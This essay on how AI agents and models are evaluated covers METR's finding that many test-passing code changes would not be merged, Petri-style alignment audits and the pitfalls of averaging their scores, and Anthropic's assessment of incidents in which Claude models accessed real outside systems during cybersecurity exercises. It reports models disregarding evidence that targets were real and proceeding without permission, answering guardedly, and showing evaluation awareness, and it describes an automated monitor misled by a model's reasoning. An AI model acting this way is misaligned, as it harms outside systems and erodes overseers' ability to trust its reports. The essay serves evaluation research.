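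The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
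| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four changes is a small sample, but the tests seem to have provided little information about anything except core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a change that passed the tests usable. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to complete a whole task.

METR calls this review holistic, but the reviewers marked each of five requirements yes or no and accepted a change only if it met all five. The comparison is therefore between a narrow list and a broader one.

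The larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), examined attempts by five AI models at 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real programming problems. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of those projects gave an overall verdict on each change, saying whether they would accept it or ask for more work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

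The published figures imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 21%. But maintainers are inconsistent, and they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this raises it to about 31%. METR estimates that the remaining gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate averages about 24 percentage points.

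Maintainers' fussiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap. They also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and METR found a similar gap when it counted any change rated above 80% as a success. The tests were rarely too strict. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them.

Work can pass every check and still be unusable. The checks may leave out a quality that users need, such as readable code. They may cover too few examples to reveal errors in the core function, or they may not cover another part of the program that the change breaks. Maintainers gave all of these as reasons for rejection. In one task from the 2025 comparison, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The 26 human-written test cases check only what the function returns, so they can't detect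 that the agent wrote its own routine for counting characters, while the human author reused one from the library.

These results no longer show how good agents are. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated tools and may have recognised some of the human changes.

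### Audits that score a model on many dimensions

An alignment audit examines how a model behaves rather than whether it finished a task. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs such audits using two other models. An auditor model invents a user and simulates the tools, and the model under test responds over many turns. A judge model then scores the whole conversation on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy (putting agreement with the user above accuracy). People read the worst-scoring conversations. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios.

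Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 built-in scenarios. Anthropic also runs a larger internal audit, with about 30 dimensions and 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about 1,150 scenarios, according to the public summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic has used a set of 362 scenarios to compare different companies' models. *Petri*, a companion summary, explains that three judge models from different companies score every conversation, and the result is the average over all conversations and judges.

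Averages are a poor way to find rare failures. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model that scores a harmless 1 in 2,299 sessions and a disastrous 10 in one other averages 1.004. Averaging over judges can also hide one judge's high score, since scores of 8, 2 and 2 average 4.

Anthropic sometimes reports the share of serious cases instead. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical report published with the model) covers evaluation awareness, among other dimensions. This means that the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. An investigator model examines each conversation with tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of awareness connect to something specific the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026)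 reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Adding this score to the others would make little sense. A model that recognises a test hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but its good scores for honesty or caution become weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. To adjust for that, a reader would need to know how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of this.

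Human checks on the scores are also incomplete. Reading the worst-scoring conversations can expose false alarms, but it can't show how many bad conversations the judge scored as harmless. For a later audit of biased reasoning, Anthropic says the judge's scores "seemed well calibrated" when people read individual transcripts, but it doesn't give a rate of agreement.

*Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, which describes a similar tool called SimpleAudit, suggests three checks for cases where nobody has labelled the right answers: scores should separate models known to be safe from models known to be unsafe, differences in scores should come mainly from the model under test, and repeated audits should give nearly the same result. The paper reports that both SimpleAudit and Petri pass. A judge that always misses one kind of fault could still pass all three checks, because missing it every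 time doesn't make scores less repeatable.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the audit as primary behavioural evidence for a broader judgement, alongside reports from pilot use, automated monitoring and a review of training data. People apparently weigh these together, much as the board does in the last step of the Mediating Assessments Protocol, instead of adding up points.

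### The September 2026 incident assessment

A more detailed example concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that verdict and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

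The researchers used four kinds of evidence for the new assessment. They read the models' reasoning and actions, and they paused the record at many points to ask the model questions. They also edited the record, for instance to make it clearer that a system was real, and let the model continue from there. Finally, they examined the models' internal activity, which they treated as weak evidence. For each of the three incidents studied in depth, they then rated separate aspects of the behaviour on a colour scale from red (most worrying) to green.

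| Model | Reading of evidence that the systems were real | Attention to real-world effects | Further concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Ignored strong evidence (red) | Treated the evidence as irrelevant to its actions (red) | Its statements may not have matched its internal state (orange) |
| Internal research model | Tested whether they were real but misread the results (yellow) | Showed some concern (green) | It may have rationalised the evidence to continue (orange) |
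| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that they were real but thought they belonged to the exercise (green) | Showed too little concern (yellow) | Did not check whether it had permission (yellow) |

To measure how far Mythos 5 had discounted evidence, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run separately. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified real systems after only 1% of its actions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model often didn't address. Still, the difference is what one would expect if the model's early impression had affected how it read later evidence, which is the problem that separate assessments are meant to reduce. A judge reading the same record in order could form the same impression.

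Recklessness needed a different test, since a model might attack a real system by honest mistake. At one decision point, about 11% of Mythos 5's continuations acknowledged that the system might be real. Added evidence that it was real raised that share to about 88%, but the share in which Mythos 5 went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet.

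Opus 4.7 had a different fault. Evidence that the target was a real business made no difference to its behaviour, because it had already classified the target as real. But a notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of engaging the target from 69% to 23%. A single verdict of "attacked a real system" would have hidden this difference, which a developer needs to know to choose a remedy.

The researchers found no attempt by any of the models to conceal evidence of its actions, but there was some evidence that Mythos 5 gave guarded answers. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question said that no operator would read the answer. A single criterion for honesty would have combined hiding actions with giving guarded answers.

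Separate ratings also kept a good ending from excusing the rest of a run. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were serious and that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, but it considered this a more severe form of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment. It published no rule for getting from the ratings to that conclusion, and it calls the ratings subjective. The procedure also differs from the Mediating Assessments Protocol because the researchers identified the main faults during the investigation rather than beforehand, and the last column of the table covers something different for each model. Criteria chosen after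 reading a run can fit it closely, but they make comparisons between runs less reliable.

For the assessment, Anthropic also tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 run, using one built to review records after the event. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, actions and results. With the reasoning visible, the monitor had accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. But removing the reasoning would not always help. In the internal model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. An AI judge could instead score the actions without the agent's account, then score the account separately and compare the two.

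### What the audits missed

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave it no warning of misalignment this severe. They lacked a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, a scenario that would have provoked the behaviour. Anthropic had also not been closely tracking biased reasoning, the dimension on which the behaviour would have shown up.

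Before the release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without a few impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Separate scores showed that the version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though by no more than scores had varied between earlier training runs. Anthropic accepted the decline and released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. In a later test, a version trained on a wider set of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

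A model can also do well on an audit overall and still have a specific weakness. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit in the model's system card. When the researchers investigating the incidents placed newer models at decision points from the original runs, Opus 5 usually behaved better than the models involved. But at the point where the internal research model had begun to engage neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost never stopped. These replays lasted a single turn and began from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would behave in its own runs.

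Nobody knows how many faults went undetected. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. A later search covered roughly 481 million. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only limited reassurance, because a search that catches 70% of such incidents, independently of one another, would still find all four about 24% of the time. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

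Anthropic chose the behaviours to rate, designed the graders and judged its own models, often using other AI models as graders. It did reach a harsher verdict in September than in July, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis. It also agreed to give METR access to records and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Outside reviews of published documents are more limited. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research organisation Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was but did not test the models.

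### Agreeing the criteria before reading the runs

Automated Information Triage, presented in a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, involves outside experts earlier. According to *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the experts first agree on what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, which milestones matter and how to score them. Software then scans the long records and the files the agent produced, and AI judges add comments. The reviewers receive a short account of each run, its main decision points and links to the original evidence.

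In the office example, the experts might make "opened every contract" a milestone. A scanner could then flag the incomplete folder listing at step 12 and link to it, and a person would decide whether it mattered. This follows the order of the Mediating Assessments Protocol more closely than the incident assessment did, since the criteria come before the evidence and the overall judgement comes last. The keynote left open whether the flagged signals are valid, whether they transfer to other tasks, and where helping a reviewer becomes automated judgement. The last question matters because an expert who sees only what the software selected can't notice what it left out, and may move towards the AI judge's assessment, as Microsoft's annotators may have done.

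Official advice is similar but more general. In July 2026, ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure, identify any sub-components and measure them separately, or at least keep them from distorting the main result. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score easily, much the same problem as relying on software tests because they are easy to run. The guide does not formally cover evaluations of agents, but it notes that many of the practices apply to them.

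The guidance also tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For an audit, that means reading conversations the judge didn't flag as well as the worst ones. Suppose 1% of the unflagged conversations contain a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing no faults, and needs to read about 300 to bring that chance down to 5%. Random reading won't find faults as rare as the four cybersecurity incidents, which involved seven runs among some 481 million transcripts. To find such rare faults before release, developers have to build scenarios that provoke them.
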